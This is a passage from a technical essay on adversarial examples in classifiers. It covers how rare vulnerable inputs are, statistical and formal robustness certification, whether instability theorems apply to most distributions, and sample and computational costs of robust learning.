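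Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that must tell positive numbers from negative ones. It is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. A number drawn uniformly from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so random tests have zero probability of finding an error, although rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every input. Tanay and Griffin asked what mechanism would make a network learn such a rule. A ReLU network cannot learn it exactly, because it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. A set of errors with zero volume would therefore have to lie on finitely many flat surfaces, which cannot come arbitrarily close to every input. Tanay and Griffin proposed an explanation that does not require pockets, in which the decision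 boundary tilts until it runs close to the data, as it did for the line of data in 10,000 dimensions.

Experiments also provided evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered an image of a digit by increasing amounts in one direction and found that the wrong label, once it appeared, persisted over a wide range of distances. They also gave 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained on MNIST, and it assigned 98 per cent of them to some digit with a probability above one half.

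Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the images that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with over 90 per cent confidence. These images varied appreciably in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. They conclude that the region for each class fills nearly all of image space. They overstate the case somewhat, because their method starts from random noise, which already varies in every direction. Their results still show that images the network confidently puts in the wrong class lie throughout image space.

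A region can have a large volume and still have almost no probability, because real pictures occupy so little of the space. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, found that adversarial examples lie mainly where a model of the training distribution assigns low probability, regardless of the attack or the network. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirmed this for attackers who ignore the probability model. But an attacker who knew that model and searched for a wrong label and a high probability together found misclassified images to which it assigned a higher probability than the originals. Low density is therefore common among adversarial examples but not necessary. The concentric spheres show this clearly, because every point on a sphere has the same density and the search by Gilmer and colleagues never left the sphere.

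The evidence still supports the claim that a test set will rarely contain an adversarial example, but not the claim that such examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets. Neither claim determines how many ordinary inputs are vulnerable.

### Rare altered inputs and rare vulnerable inputs

An attacker can start from a vulnerable input and produce an altered input. The probability of drawing an altered input by chance can be zero even when most inputs are vulnerable.

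| Case | Chance of drawing an adversarial example | Share of inputs that are vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-number classifier | Zero | All |
| Unstable network on the cube | Zero | One half |
| ReLU network on the spheres | None in 20 million draws | Most, at a distance of about 0.18 |
| Network in part (iii)(b) of the cube theorem | Zero | $k/2^{n+1}$, which can be tiny |

An ordinary test set measures only the middle column. Measuring the last column requires a search of the surroundings of each test input.

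The network with squared activations in the experiments by Gilmer and colleagues shows that a classifier can have a very low error rate and still make errors that an attacker can find. In suitably rotated input coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_{500}$, its decision boundary is the ellipsoid $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$. It classifies both spheres perfectly only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, most of them lay outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was $10^{-11}$ or lower. At a random point on the inner sphere, each $z_i^2$ is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards an axis whose coefficient exceeds 1, because the sum on that axis equals the coefficient.

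Gilmer and colleagues also started the same network from a perfect set of coefficients and trained it further. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps their search found errors again.

### Stable on the whole sample, unstable later

Vulnerable inputs are rare in part (iii)(b) of the theorem by Bastounis and colleagues. The proof takes the stable network from the cube construction, a range check with limit $(1+\varepsilon/2)/\sqrt{n}$, and changes the data. It multiplies $k$ of the $2^n$ vertices with label 1 by $1+\varepsilon/2$ and leaves the other $2^n-k$ in place. This puts those $k$ vertices on the corners of the network's decision boundary. The network classifies them correctly, but almost every small step away from them changes its output, as with the vertices in the unstable network.

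Each vertex has probability $1/2^{n+1}$, so a future input is one of the moved vertices with probability $k/2^{n+1}$. A sample of $M$ independent examples contains none of them with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{2^{n+1}}\right)^M,$$

and the network is then stable at every training and validation example.

With $n = 20$ and $k = 100$, the probability of drawing a moved vertex is 100/2,097,152, or about 1 in 21,000. A sample of 10,000 examples contains no moved vertex 62 per cent of the time, or 99.5 per cent of the time if $k = 1$.

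A sample without moved vertices can even make the wrong network look best. For $n = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the unmoved vertices have coordinates of ±0.224, and every label-0 input has a coordinate beyond 0.447 in size. If some label-0 examples come close to 0.447, the limit that leaves the widest margin on the sample is halfway between, at 0.335, which is exactly where the moved vertices lie. A limit of 0.391 would give every input a margin of at least 0.056, but the sample provides no reason to choose it. Bastounis and colleagues compare the missing vertices to "dark data", which exist but which nobody can access.

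### How much data a guarantee needs

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk requires certifying the model on datasets that are exponentially large in $n$. This is correct if the goal is to catch a moved vertex and $k$ stays fixed. A sample needs about $3 \times 2^{n+1}/k$ examples to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one moved vertex. That is about 63,000 examples for $n = 20$ and $k = 100$, and the number doubles with every added dimension.

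But every added dimension also halves the failure rate. At $n = 100$, with $k$ still 100, a system that received a billion inputs a second would receive a moved vertex about once every 800 billion years on average. If $k$ grows in proportion to $2^n$ instead, the failure rate and the necessary sample size both stay constant. The amount of data needed depends on how rare a failure one wants to exclude, not on the dimension itself.

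Testing a classifier on random inputs bounds its rate of instability for any data distribution. Let $p$ be the unknown share of inputs at which the classifier is unstable at a given radius, and suppose we check $M$ fresh inputs. If $p$ were greater than $3/M$, the chance of finding no unstable input would be at most $(1-3/M)^M$, which is below 5 per cent. So if all $M$ inputs pass, $p$ is at most about $3/M$ with 95 per cent confidence. For 10,000 inputs, the bound is about 1 in 3,300, well above the true rate of 1 in 21,000 in the example. Establishing a rate below one in a million takes about three million inputs, whether they have 20 dimensions or 3,072.

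The bound requires the classifier to be fixed before the test inputs are drawn. If developers check 1,000 networks on the same inputs and keep one that passes, the bound must cover every network they might have kept. The 3 in the bound, which is the natural logarithm of 20, then rises to the natural logarithm of 20,000, or 9.9. This increase is modest, but developers can calculate it only if they know how many networks they checked.

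Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, extend this kind of test to all radii at once and to every level of the network's stated confidence. They record two numbers for each input, its distance to the nearest change of label and the network's confidence, so the required sample size does not depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the training method. A sample of about 990,000 images gives 99 per cent statistical confidence that counterexamples make up less than one in 10,000 inputs at every radius and network confidence level where the sample contains none. For a single radius chosen in advance, about 46,000 images are enough.

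The guarantees held on separate test data in 211 of 230 trials on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Blohm and colleagues made their samples by adding noise to validation images, and they suggest that the mismatch between these samples and real images may explain many of the 19 failures.

No finite sample can establish that $p$ is zero. If $p = 1/M^2$, a sample of $M$ inputs contains no unstable one with probability about $1-1/M$, so a method that reports "no unstable inputs" whenever it finds none in the sample would nearly always be wrong for such a distribution. Knowing the network fully would not help either, because the data may lie on its decision boundary, as in part (iii)(a) of the theorem. Ruling out instability completely therefore requires an assumption about where the data lie.

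### When a low rate is enough

A bound on $p$ is useful when inputs arrive at random from the tested distribution. If a hospital's classifier is unstable at 1 in 21,000 scans and receives 1,000 a day, a vulnerable scan arrives about once every three weeks. That scan causes harm only if something alters it in a way that changes the classifier's output. Even an attacker who can alter every scan, but can't choose which scans arrive, can cause errors on at most 1 in 21,000 of the scans the classifier would otherwise get right.

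The bound offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the starting input. In the example with $n = 20$, an attacker who can draw inputs from the same source and test them needs about 21,000 attempts on average to find a vulnerable one, which is easy with software. An attacker who knows the network's weights may need far fewer.

An average can also hide failures concentrated in one group. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for regulating AI, partly addresses this by testing each output category separately. Its method scores the robustness of random inputs from a category and averages the scores, with a guaranteed limit on the average's error. But that average can still hide failures in a small group within the category. If one kind of patient accounts for 0.03 per cent of the scans, a classifier could be unstable for every such patient and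 still satisfy the bound from 10,000 clean checks.

A change in the data can also undo the guarantee. Let $\Lambda$ be the total variation distance between the tested distribution and the new one, which is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. The unstable share can then rise from $p$ to as much as $p+\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is 1 per cent, a bound of 0.03 per cent becomes 1.03 per cent.

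Blohm and colleagues prove a similar result for inputs that the network classifies confidently. If at least a share $p_{\min}$ of inputs reach the chosen confidence level, a shift of $\Lambda$ raises their bound on the unstable share of those inputs from $\epsilon/p_{\min}$ to $(\epsilon+\Lambda)/(p_{\min}-\Lambda)$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, as in some of their experiments, a shift of 0.1 per cent raises the bound from 1 per cent to 12 per cent.

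### The cost of checking one input

All these bounds assume that we can check whether a given input is unstable. This is easy for the range check on the cube but hard for ReLU networks in general. A ReLU network is linear once we know which units are on, but if $m$ units could be on or off near the input, there are up to $2^m$ linear cases to examine.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) illustrates the difficulty by turning any logical formula made of three-term clauses, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", into a small ReLU network. When each variable is set to 0 or 1, the network outputs the number of clauses satisfied. It outputs 0 when every input is 1/2, and no input gives a higher output than the best assignment of zeros and ones.

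Suppose a classifier answers 1 when the output is at least $m-\tfrac12$, where $m$ here is the number of clauses. Its label at the midpoint is 0, and a change of at most 1/2 per coordinate can flip that label exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. A fast, exact check of whether the label can flip at this one input would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses needs a network of only about 1,260 units. This is a worst-case result. Exact verifiers can handle some networks, but Blohm and colleagues describe formal verification as limited to small ones.

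Checks that take less computation can miss unstable inputs or fail to confirm stable ones. An attack that finds a change of label proves that the input is unstable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is stable. Random noise is an even weaker test, since Sutton and colleagues prove that it almost never crosses a nearby flat boundary in high dimensions. Approximate verifiers prove that some inputs are stable and leave others undecided. Counting every undecided input as unstable keeps the bound on $p$ valid but makes it pessimistic. In experiments by Blohm and colleagues, one such verifier took about four hours to process 31,635 digits for a network with 1.7 million parameters.

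Randomised smoothing classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it, and needs no access to the network's internals. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share $q > 1/2$ of all possible votes, no change to the input shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$ can alter the result. For $\sigma = 0.5$, a certified radius of 0.14 requires 61 per cent of the votes. Estimating $q$ reliably takes many runs of the network. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used 2,000 runs per image and certified 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures at that radius. At this rate, checking 10,000 inputs takes 20 million runs.

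They then replaced the certificate with a test that needs a single run, plus 50 to choose the label, and used a separate sample to set how strict the test should be. The test approved 56 per cent of the pictures. Its distribution-free guarantee is that, on average, at most 5 per cent of inputs are approved even though an attack has flipped their label. The guarantee does not apply to any particular input, class or group.

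A mathematically sound method can still fail as software. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier certification programs, some of which relied on approximations that do not guarantee a correct answer. They wrote a certifier whose code they proved correct. Errors in a check also affect the statistical bound. If a check catches only half of the unstable inputs, $M$ clean results limit the unstable share to $6/M$ instead of $3/M$. If nobody knows what fraction it catches, the clean results limit only the share of inputs that the check would flag.

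## Whether "uncountably many distributions" means most distributions

Random testing bounds how often a classifier fails under the distribution the test inputs are drawn from. It doesn't show how many distributions cause problems. The fixed-size theorem and the cube theorem each hold for an uncountable family of data distributions, but that alone doesn't show that they hold for most distributions.

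An infinite set is countable if a list can include all its members, as with the whole numbers, and uncountable otherwise. An uncountable set can still be negligible. For example, uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1 have no 7 among their decimal digits, but a number drawn uniformly from that interval has no 7 in its first 100 digits with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003 per cent, and no 7 at all with probability zero. *Probability as typicality* gives a similar example, the non-normal numbers, in which some digits or blocks of digits appear too often. The set of these numbers is also uncountable and has length zero.

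### What varies within the two families

The distributions in the cube family differ only in where the label-0 half of the probability lies. Bastounis and colleagues get an uncountable family by putting that half on a single point and letting the point move. In the two-dimensional picture, a single number, the point's angle on the circle, identifies each distribution. The unstable inputs are the label-1 vertices, which stay fixed, so moving the point has no effect on the instability.

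The families in the fixed-size theorem are just as narrow. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić use one number between 1/2 and 1 to stretch the alternating pattern of labels, and another between 1/4 and 3/4 to shift the data points within it.

Cardinality, the number of members in a set, cannot show whether either family is exceptional or normal. Each has as many members as there are real numbers, but so do the set of all data distributions and many families with the opposite property. The cube theorem also proves that a stable network exists for every distribution in its own family, so it implies just as directly that uncountably many distributions allow a stable network.

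Bastounis and colleagues do not state that most distributions cause instability. They call the family large, and in their conclusion they write of "families of exceptions" on which networks "may and likely will fail". "Exceptions" is the better description. The theorem does not support "likely", because its probabilities are over samples and perturbations, not over distributions or training outcomes.

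The theorem covers a narrow family of distributions, but avoidable instability of this kind may be possible for far more. If the vertices had unequal shares of the probability, the same network would still be unstable at all of them. And whenever there is a gap between two classes, some zero-error classifier has its boundary right next to one of them.

### Why there is no standard uniform law

For finitely many cases, "most" can mean more than half of them, and for points in a cube it can mean more than half the volume. Distributions over a continuous input space take infinitely many numbers to describe, and volume has no counterpart in infinitely many dimensions. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke give a short proof of this in *Prevalence* for vector spaces that can be covered by countably many small balls. Suppose that moving a set never changes its volume and that some ball has finite volume. In infinitely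 many dimensions, this ball contains infinitely many separate balls of a quarter of its radius. These all have the same volume, so their total can be finite only if each has volume zero. But countably many balls of this size cover the whole space, so the whole space would also have volume zero.

This proof rules out the usual model for a uniform law over distributions, but not every candidate, because distributions do not form a vector space (shifting one can produce negative probabilities). Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, note that uniform distributions over general spaces are ill-defined or may not exist.

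This difficulty doesn't arise for digital images because there are only finitely many of them. But "uniform" still has more than one meaning, and the choice of meaning matters, for example with two-label colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

One option is to make all images equally likely and label each by a coin flip. Every image has at least 3,072 neighbours that differ from it by one brightness step in one coordinate, and the chance that all of them share its label is at most $2^{-3072}$. For practically every image, one such step can therefore change a perfectly accurate classifier's answer. Instability is typical of accurate classifiers in this case, but only because the labels are random.

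Another option is to draw a distribution uniformly from all the ways of dividing probability among the image-label pairs. Almost every such distribution gives each image some chance of either label, and even the best classifier is then wrong on about 25 per cent of inputs.

One could choose another prior over distributions. A prior that puts all its weight on the cube family makes that family typical, while most other priors give it probability zero. Any prior gives "most distributions" a definite meaning, but someone has to justify the choice, and neither instability theorem includes a prior.

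### Typical in the sense of Baire category

A third approach needs no prior, only a notion of when two distributions are close. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) uses the weak topology. Roughly, two distributions are close if we can turn the first into the second by moving most of the probability a very short distance and the small remainder any distance.

A set of distributions is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that contains no distribution in the set. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Mathematicians often call a property typical if the distributions without it form a meagre set. This makes sense here because the distributions over labelled points of a cube form a complete space, and by the Baire category theorem no open region of a complete space is meagre.

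The following derivation, which is not from Belot or the papers on instability, applies these definitions to class separation. For $d > 0$, let $S_d$ be the set of distributions whose classes are at least $d$ apart, including distributions with only one class.

1. $S_d$ is closed. If a distribution $\mu$ is not in $S_d$, there are two inputs with different labels, less than $d$ apart, such that $\mu$ gives positive probability to every ball around either of them with its label. Choose two balls so small that every point of one is less than $d$ from every point of the other. *The topology of spaces of probability measures, I* (2011) proves that the distributions giving an open set more than a fixed probability form an open set. All distributions close enough to $\mu$ therefore also give positive probability to both labelled balls, and none of them is in $S_d$.
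2. $S_d$ has empty interior. Pick any input $z$, and let $\rho$ put half its probability on $z$ with label 0 and half on $z$ with label 1. For any $\mu$ in $S_d$ and any $\eta$ between 0 and 1, the mixture $(1-\eta)\mu + \eta\rho$ has no class separation. It differs from $\mu$ by at most $\eta$ in the probability of any event, so distributions outside $S_d$ lie arbitrarily close to $\mu$.
3. A closed set with empty interior is nowhere dense. Every distribution with some positive class separation belongs to at least one of $S_1, S_{1/2}, S_{1/3}, \dots$, so all of them together form a meagre set.

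A typical distribution in this sense has no gap between its classes. Both families of hard distributions are therefore negligible, since their classes are at least $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$ apart in the cube construction and at least $\delta$ apart in the fixed-size one.

This is much less alarming than it sounds, because $\eta$ can be arbitrarily small. If $\eta$ is one in a million, a classifier that is accurate and stable on all of $\mu$ remains so on at least 99.9999 per cent of the new data. A sample of 10,000 examples would contain none of the mixed-label trace 99 per cent of the time.

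Baire category does not settle whether failures are rare or frequent. For a fixed radius $r$, a classifier fails on an input if some change of size at most $r$ gives the input a wrong label. If a distribution puts half its probability on a point with label 0 and half on a point with label 1, more than $4r$ away, then for every distribution close enough to it, the rule that picks the nearer of the two points fails on fewer than one input in a million. If both halves instead lie on the same point $z$, every distribution close enough to that one has at least 49 per cent of its probability within $r$ of $z$ under each label. Any classifier has to give $z$ a single label, so it fails on every input within $r$ of $z$ that has the other label. The distributions close to each example form an open region, and no open region is meagre, so neither rare nor frequent failure is typical. Both regions also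 contain distributions with no class separation.

The result about separation also depends on how closeness is defined. Belot calls the weak topology very natural, but only one of several natural options. Suppose two distributions counted as close only if moving every input a short distance, while keeping its label, could turn one into the other. If the classes are $d$ apart and no input moves more than $d/4$, the classes remain at least $d/2$ apart. Separated distributions would then form an open set, so they would no longer be negligible.

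Category can also conflict with probability where both apply. Hunt and colleagues give the example of the Liouville numbers, which fractions approximate exceptionally well. These numbers are typical among real numbers in the sense of category, but a number drawn uniformly from an interval has probability zero of being one. Hunt and colleagues proposed prevalence as a closer substitute for "almost every" in infinitely many dimensions, but their definition relies on shifting sets within a vector space, and probability distributions do not form a vector space.

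### Comparison with the no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems are older claims about all possible distributions, but they deal with accuracy instead of stability. The original version is about averages. In an example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the labels of six. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy is 50 per cent. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the general result that, on average over all distributions, no classifier beats random guessing on the test set.

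That average treats all distributions as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates that, under the same assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. The paper considers simplicity-based priors as an alternative. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform assumption has no justification and in effect assumes that learning is impossible. The same objection applies to the coin-flip labelling of images.

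A later version drops the average and applies when the sample contains at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs. For every learning method, there is then a distribution on which that method's expected error is at least 1/4, although another method makes no errors there. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić compare their fixed-size theorem with this version and call their own statements "much stronger", partly because those statements hold for uncountably many labellings and distributions.

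| | Worst-case no-free-lunch theorem | Fixed-size theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | Any given learning method | Every ReLU network of given dimensions |
| What the hard distribution depends on | The method and the sample size | The size of the perturbation |
| How it fails | Expected error of at least 1/4 | Errors next to at least $q$ data points |
| What succeeds on the same data | Another method | A larger network |

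The fixed-size theorem is stronger in the second row, because one distribution works for networks of every size, while the no-free-lunch theorem may need a new one for each method. The fixed-size theorem is weaker in other respects, since it covers only ReLU networks and the $q$ points may be a tiny share of the data, so neither theorem implies the other. The appeal to uncountability adds very little, because one can place the no-free-lunch theorem's finite set of inputs anywhere in a continuous input space, which gives uncountably many hard distributions there too.

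Unlike the two instability theorems, Belot's result is about most distributions. It applies to learners that see an endless sequence of zeros and ones and forecast the probability of the next digit. For any forecasting method, the distributions on which it succeeds form a meagre set. The proof shows that any open region of distributions contains a smaller region in which, at many later steps, the true odds strongly favour whichever outcome the method considers less likely.

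Forecasting can still work in practice despite Belot's result. Belot notes that if the source is a coin with a fixed bias, estimating that bias is straightforward. Such coins form a meagre subset of all sources, so a negligible set can contain the cases that matter.

### What a worst-case result rules out

One counterexample is enough to refute a distribution-free guarantee, so uncountably many refute it no further. Refuting such guarantees is the legitimate use of both instability theorems. By the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem, a method that assumes nothing about the data cannot be guaranteed in advance to be accurate, so it cannot be guaranteed to be both accurate and stable. The cube theorem shows that even a classifier with zero error on the whole distribution may be unstable. The limit on advance guarantees does not apply to tests of a finished classifier on fresh inputs.

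Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that every method that uses only data must favour some situations over others. They recommend treating standard methods as taking two inputs, the data and an explicit model that expresses an assumption. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, takes a class of candidate classifiers, and we can reasonably expect it to do as well as possible relative to that class. For stability, the method must also use the assumption, and a loss that only counts errors does not use class separation.

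Bastounis and colleagues similarly call for learning theory to rethink its distribution-agnostic frameworks and "introduce more appropriate models of reality". Exact class separation would be a poor assumption for such a model, because every separated distribution has unseparated ones arbitrarily close to it, so no finite sample can confirm separation. A testable model has to allow a small share of exceptions, as the localisation conditions for image classes already do.

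## Whether stable classifiers can be learned for every distribution

Learning theory can give distribution-free guarantees despite the no-free-lunch theorem because the learner only has to do about as well as the best classifier in a class chosen in advance. For stability, the learner must find a stable classifier from a sample, so it is not enough for the class to contain one. Almost nothing is learnable if the learner must give the true label at every altered input, but if it only has to keep the original input's label at those inputs, every class that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also robustly learnable.

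### When the label must be right at every nearby input

Gourdeau and colleagues study inputs made of zeros and ones, and use the error-region definition. They prove that no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every distribution from a number of examples polynomial in the number of bits, even if the attacker can flip only one bit and the learner has unlimited computing time. A trivial class has either one rule or two rules that disagree on every input, so one example is enough to identify the right one.

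Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, give a very short proof for conjunctions, the rules that output 1 only when every bit in some list equals 1. Let rule A list only bit 1, let rule B list bits 1 and 2, and put all the probability on the input made entirely of zeros. Both rules label that input 0, so the learner sees the same data whichever rule is true. If the attacker flips bit 1, rule A outputs 1 and rule B still outputs 0, so whatever the learner's classifier outputs on the flipped input is wrong under one of the two rules. If the true rule is picked by a coin flip, then with probability at least one half the attacker can cause an error on every input drawn from the distribution, whichever learner is used.

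The same argument covers any class with two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another. If we change the first input into the second one bit at a time, the rules must start to disagree at some step. When a distribution puts all its probability on the input just before that step, no number of examples is enough to learn a stable classifier.

The original proof gives every input some probability, so the failure does not depend on impossible inputs. If bits 1 and 2 each have a one-in-a-billion chance of being 1, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that both bits will be 0 in every one of a million examples.

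A classifier that always answers 0 is accurate and perfectly stable on the all-zero input. It fails only because the definition also requires it to correctly label an input that the distribution never produces, so this failure is not instability as defined at the start.

### What assumptions and queries restore

Assumptions about the distribution remove part of the difficulty. Gourdeau and colleagues consider distributions in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. Conjunctions on $n$ bits are then robustly learnable from polynomially many examples if the attacker can flip about $\log n$ bits. If the number of flips grows faster than $\log n$, polynomially many examples are not enough, even when all inputs are equally likely.

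The learner starts with a list of all $n$ bits and removes any bit that is 0 in an example with label 1. Suppose $n = 100$ and all inputs are equally likely. If the true list has 5 bits, about 590 examples are enough to find it exactly with 99 per cent confidence. If it has 40 bits, the learner needs $2 \times 10^{13}$ examples for the same confidence, because label 1 almost never occurs.

The learner does not need those examples against an attacker with 5 flips. Its list always includes the true list, so its rule can be wrong only where the true answer is 1, and fewer than one input in a million is within 5 flips of such a point. But with 20 flips, the attacker can reach such a point from more than half of all inputs, and a sample of a billion examples would most likely contain no label 1.

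Letting the learner ask for the true label of any input also helps. It can then find a conjunction exactly by starting from all ones and switching off one bit at a time. If it can ask only about inputs near its training examples, the limit of about $\log n$ flips remains when all inputs are equally likely.

Gourdeau and colleagues therefore introduce a stronger query, which lets the learner check whether its current classifier matches the truth everywhere within some distance of a training example. If it doesn't, the learner receives a point where the two disagree. Conjunctions become learnable for every distribution when that distance equals the attacker's reach, but remain unlearnable for some distributions when it is shorter. For inputs of 100 bits, about 7,400 examples and at most about 7,500 queries are enough for a robust error below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

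Someone who knows the true labels has to answer these queries. Gourdeau and colleagues cite an experiment with handwritten characters in which a learning algorithm often queried inputs that looked meaningless to people.

### When only the original label has to persist

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which the classifier must give the original label to every allowed alteration of an input. Its result depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. The VC dimension is the largest $k$ for which classifiers in the class can produce all $2^k$ zero-one labellings of some set of $k$ inputs.

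Thresholds on a line, which give label 1 to everything at or above some number, have VC dimension 1. A threshold can give a single point either label, but with two points it can't give label 1 to the left one and label 0 to the right one. Linear classifiers in $n$ dimensions have VC dimension $n+1$, and ReLU networks of any fixed size also have finite VC dimension. In the ordinary PAC framework, a class is learnable for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

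Montasser and colleagues prove that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning against any set of alterations, provided the learner knows which alterations the attacker is allowed to make. For every distribution, the learner's robust error comes close to the lowest that any classifier in the class achieves. But the learner may have to output a classifier from outside the class, which is known as improper learning.

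Their counterexample to proper learning is a class of VC dimension 1. In one version, 300 inputs, all with label 1, lie so far apart that the attacker can't move any two of them to the same point. For each choice of 100 of these inputs, the class has a classifier that outputs 0 at one point within the attacker's reach of each chosen input and 1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output 0 at the same point.

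The distribution is uniform over 200 of the inputs, so the classifier with weak points only near the other 100 is perfectly robust. A learner with 100 examples can keep the weak points away from the inputs in those examples, but the examples don't identify which other inputs belong to the distribution. If the 200 inputs were chosen at random, the learner's expected robust error is at least 25 per cent. A majority vote of any three classifiers in the class avoids this error. At most one of the three can be wrong at any point, so the vote gives 1 everywhere.

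The all-zero input shows that the positive and negative results are consistent. The table gives the outcome for three learned rules when the attacker can flip one bit.

| Learned rule | True label required, A is true | True label required, B is true | Original label required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bit 1) | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| B (bits 1 and 2) | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Always 0 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

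No rule succeeds in both middle columns, and the sample is not enough to determine which column applies. The last column is the same whichever rule is true, because it depends only on the label of the original input, which the sample contains. Small alterations to a photograph rarely change its true label, so the last column better describes the task of classifying photographs.

The guarantee is limited by the best classifier in the class. On the alternating line in the fixed-size theorem, no network of the given dimensions is stable at every data point, so the guarantee cannot ensure complete stability there. A stable network of the same architecture does exist for the cube, so a learner that checks altered inputs can find a classifier that is stable on nearly all the data.

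### How much data robustness costs

Montasser and colleagues' 2019 bound on the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the VC dimension $v$ times the dual VC dimension $v^*$. The dual dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers, can be almost as large as $2^{v+1}$. For $v = 10$, the bound could therefore be about 2,000 times what ordinary learning requires.

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed this factor for problems where some classifier in the class has zero robust error. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved this and extended it to problems where no classifier in the class has zero robust error. When one does, order $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\epsilon$ examples are enough for a robust error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$,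 which is the same number that ordinary learning needs, up to a constant factor.

For every subset of the sample, Hanneke and Shaeiri's method picks a classifier from the class that gives the right label at every point the attacker can reach from each example in the subset. It then combines these classifiers by vote. To bound the error, they remove each of the $m$ examples in turn and check whether the vote based on the rest fails at any point the attacker can reach from the removed example. They mark one such point for each of the $q$ removed examples where the vote fails.

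1. At a marked point, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong, which is at least a quarter of all the classifiers. It follows that at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong at $q/5$ or more of the marked points.
2. When $q$ exceeds $v$, a class with VC dimension $v$ can produce at most $(eq/v)^v$ different patterns of errors on $q$ points, so a large number of these subsets must share one pattern.
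3. A classifier is never wrong near an example in its own subset. All the subsets that share the pattern must therefore leave out the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do so.

Together, these facts imply that $q \le 60v$. A removed example is as good a test as a fresh one, so the expected robust error after training on $m-1$ examples is at most $60v/m$. For the cube in ten dimensions, the range checks with a separate limit for each of the 20 faces have VC dimension 20. With 120,000 examples, the expected share of inputs that the vote misclassifies under some change shorter than 0.158 is at most 1 per cent.

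This result compares worst cases, so robustness can still require more data for particular distributions. Montasser and colleagues cite earlier work on two Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough to learn an accurate classifier but a robust one needs at least order $\sqrt{d}/\log d$. Learning a linear classifier for every distribution already takes order $d$ examples, so the worst-case comparison doesn't reflect this increase.

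The vote can also take a lot of computation. Using all subsets requires training $2^m$ classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that each vote can instead use on the order of $v^*$ random subsets, plus a logarithmic term. Montasser proved that, for some classes, a learner that can only call a robust training procedure needs on the order of $v^*$ calls, however many examples it has. Each call also has to fit its examples robustly, and for ReLU networks, even checking robustness exactly on one example is NP-complete.

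### When finding the classifier takes too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known methods produce vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argue against the data explanation by proving that relatively few examples are enough for a broad set of tasks. They also construct a task for which finding a robust classifier does take too much computation.

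A later construction by Gourdeau and colleagues is the easiest to follow. It starts from any learning problem that is too hard for efficient algorithms, repeats each of the $n$ input bits $2k+1$ times, and appends the correct label as one extra bit. With $n = 100$ and $k = 5$, each input has 1,101 bits. A classifier that reads only the last bit is always right on unaltered inputs, but flipping that bit makes it wrong. A robust classifier exists, because it can take a majority vote within each block of 11 copies, which corrects any 5 flips, and then apply the original rule. But learning a robust classifier requires learning that rule, which is too hard for efficient algorithms. As in the fixed-size theorem, the data contain an easy feature that an attacker can erase.

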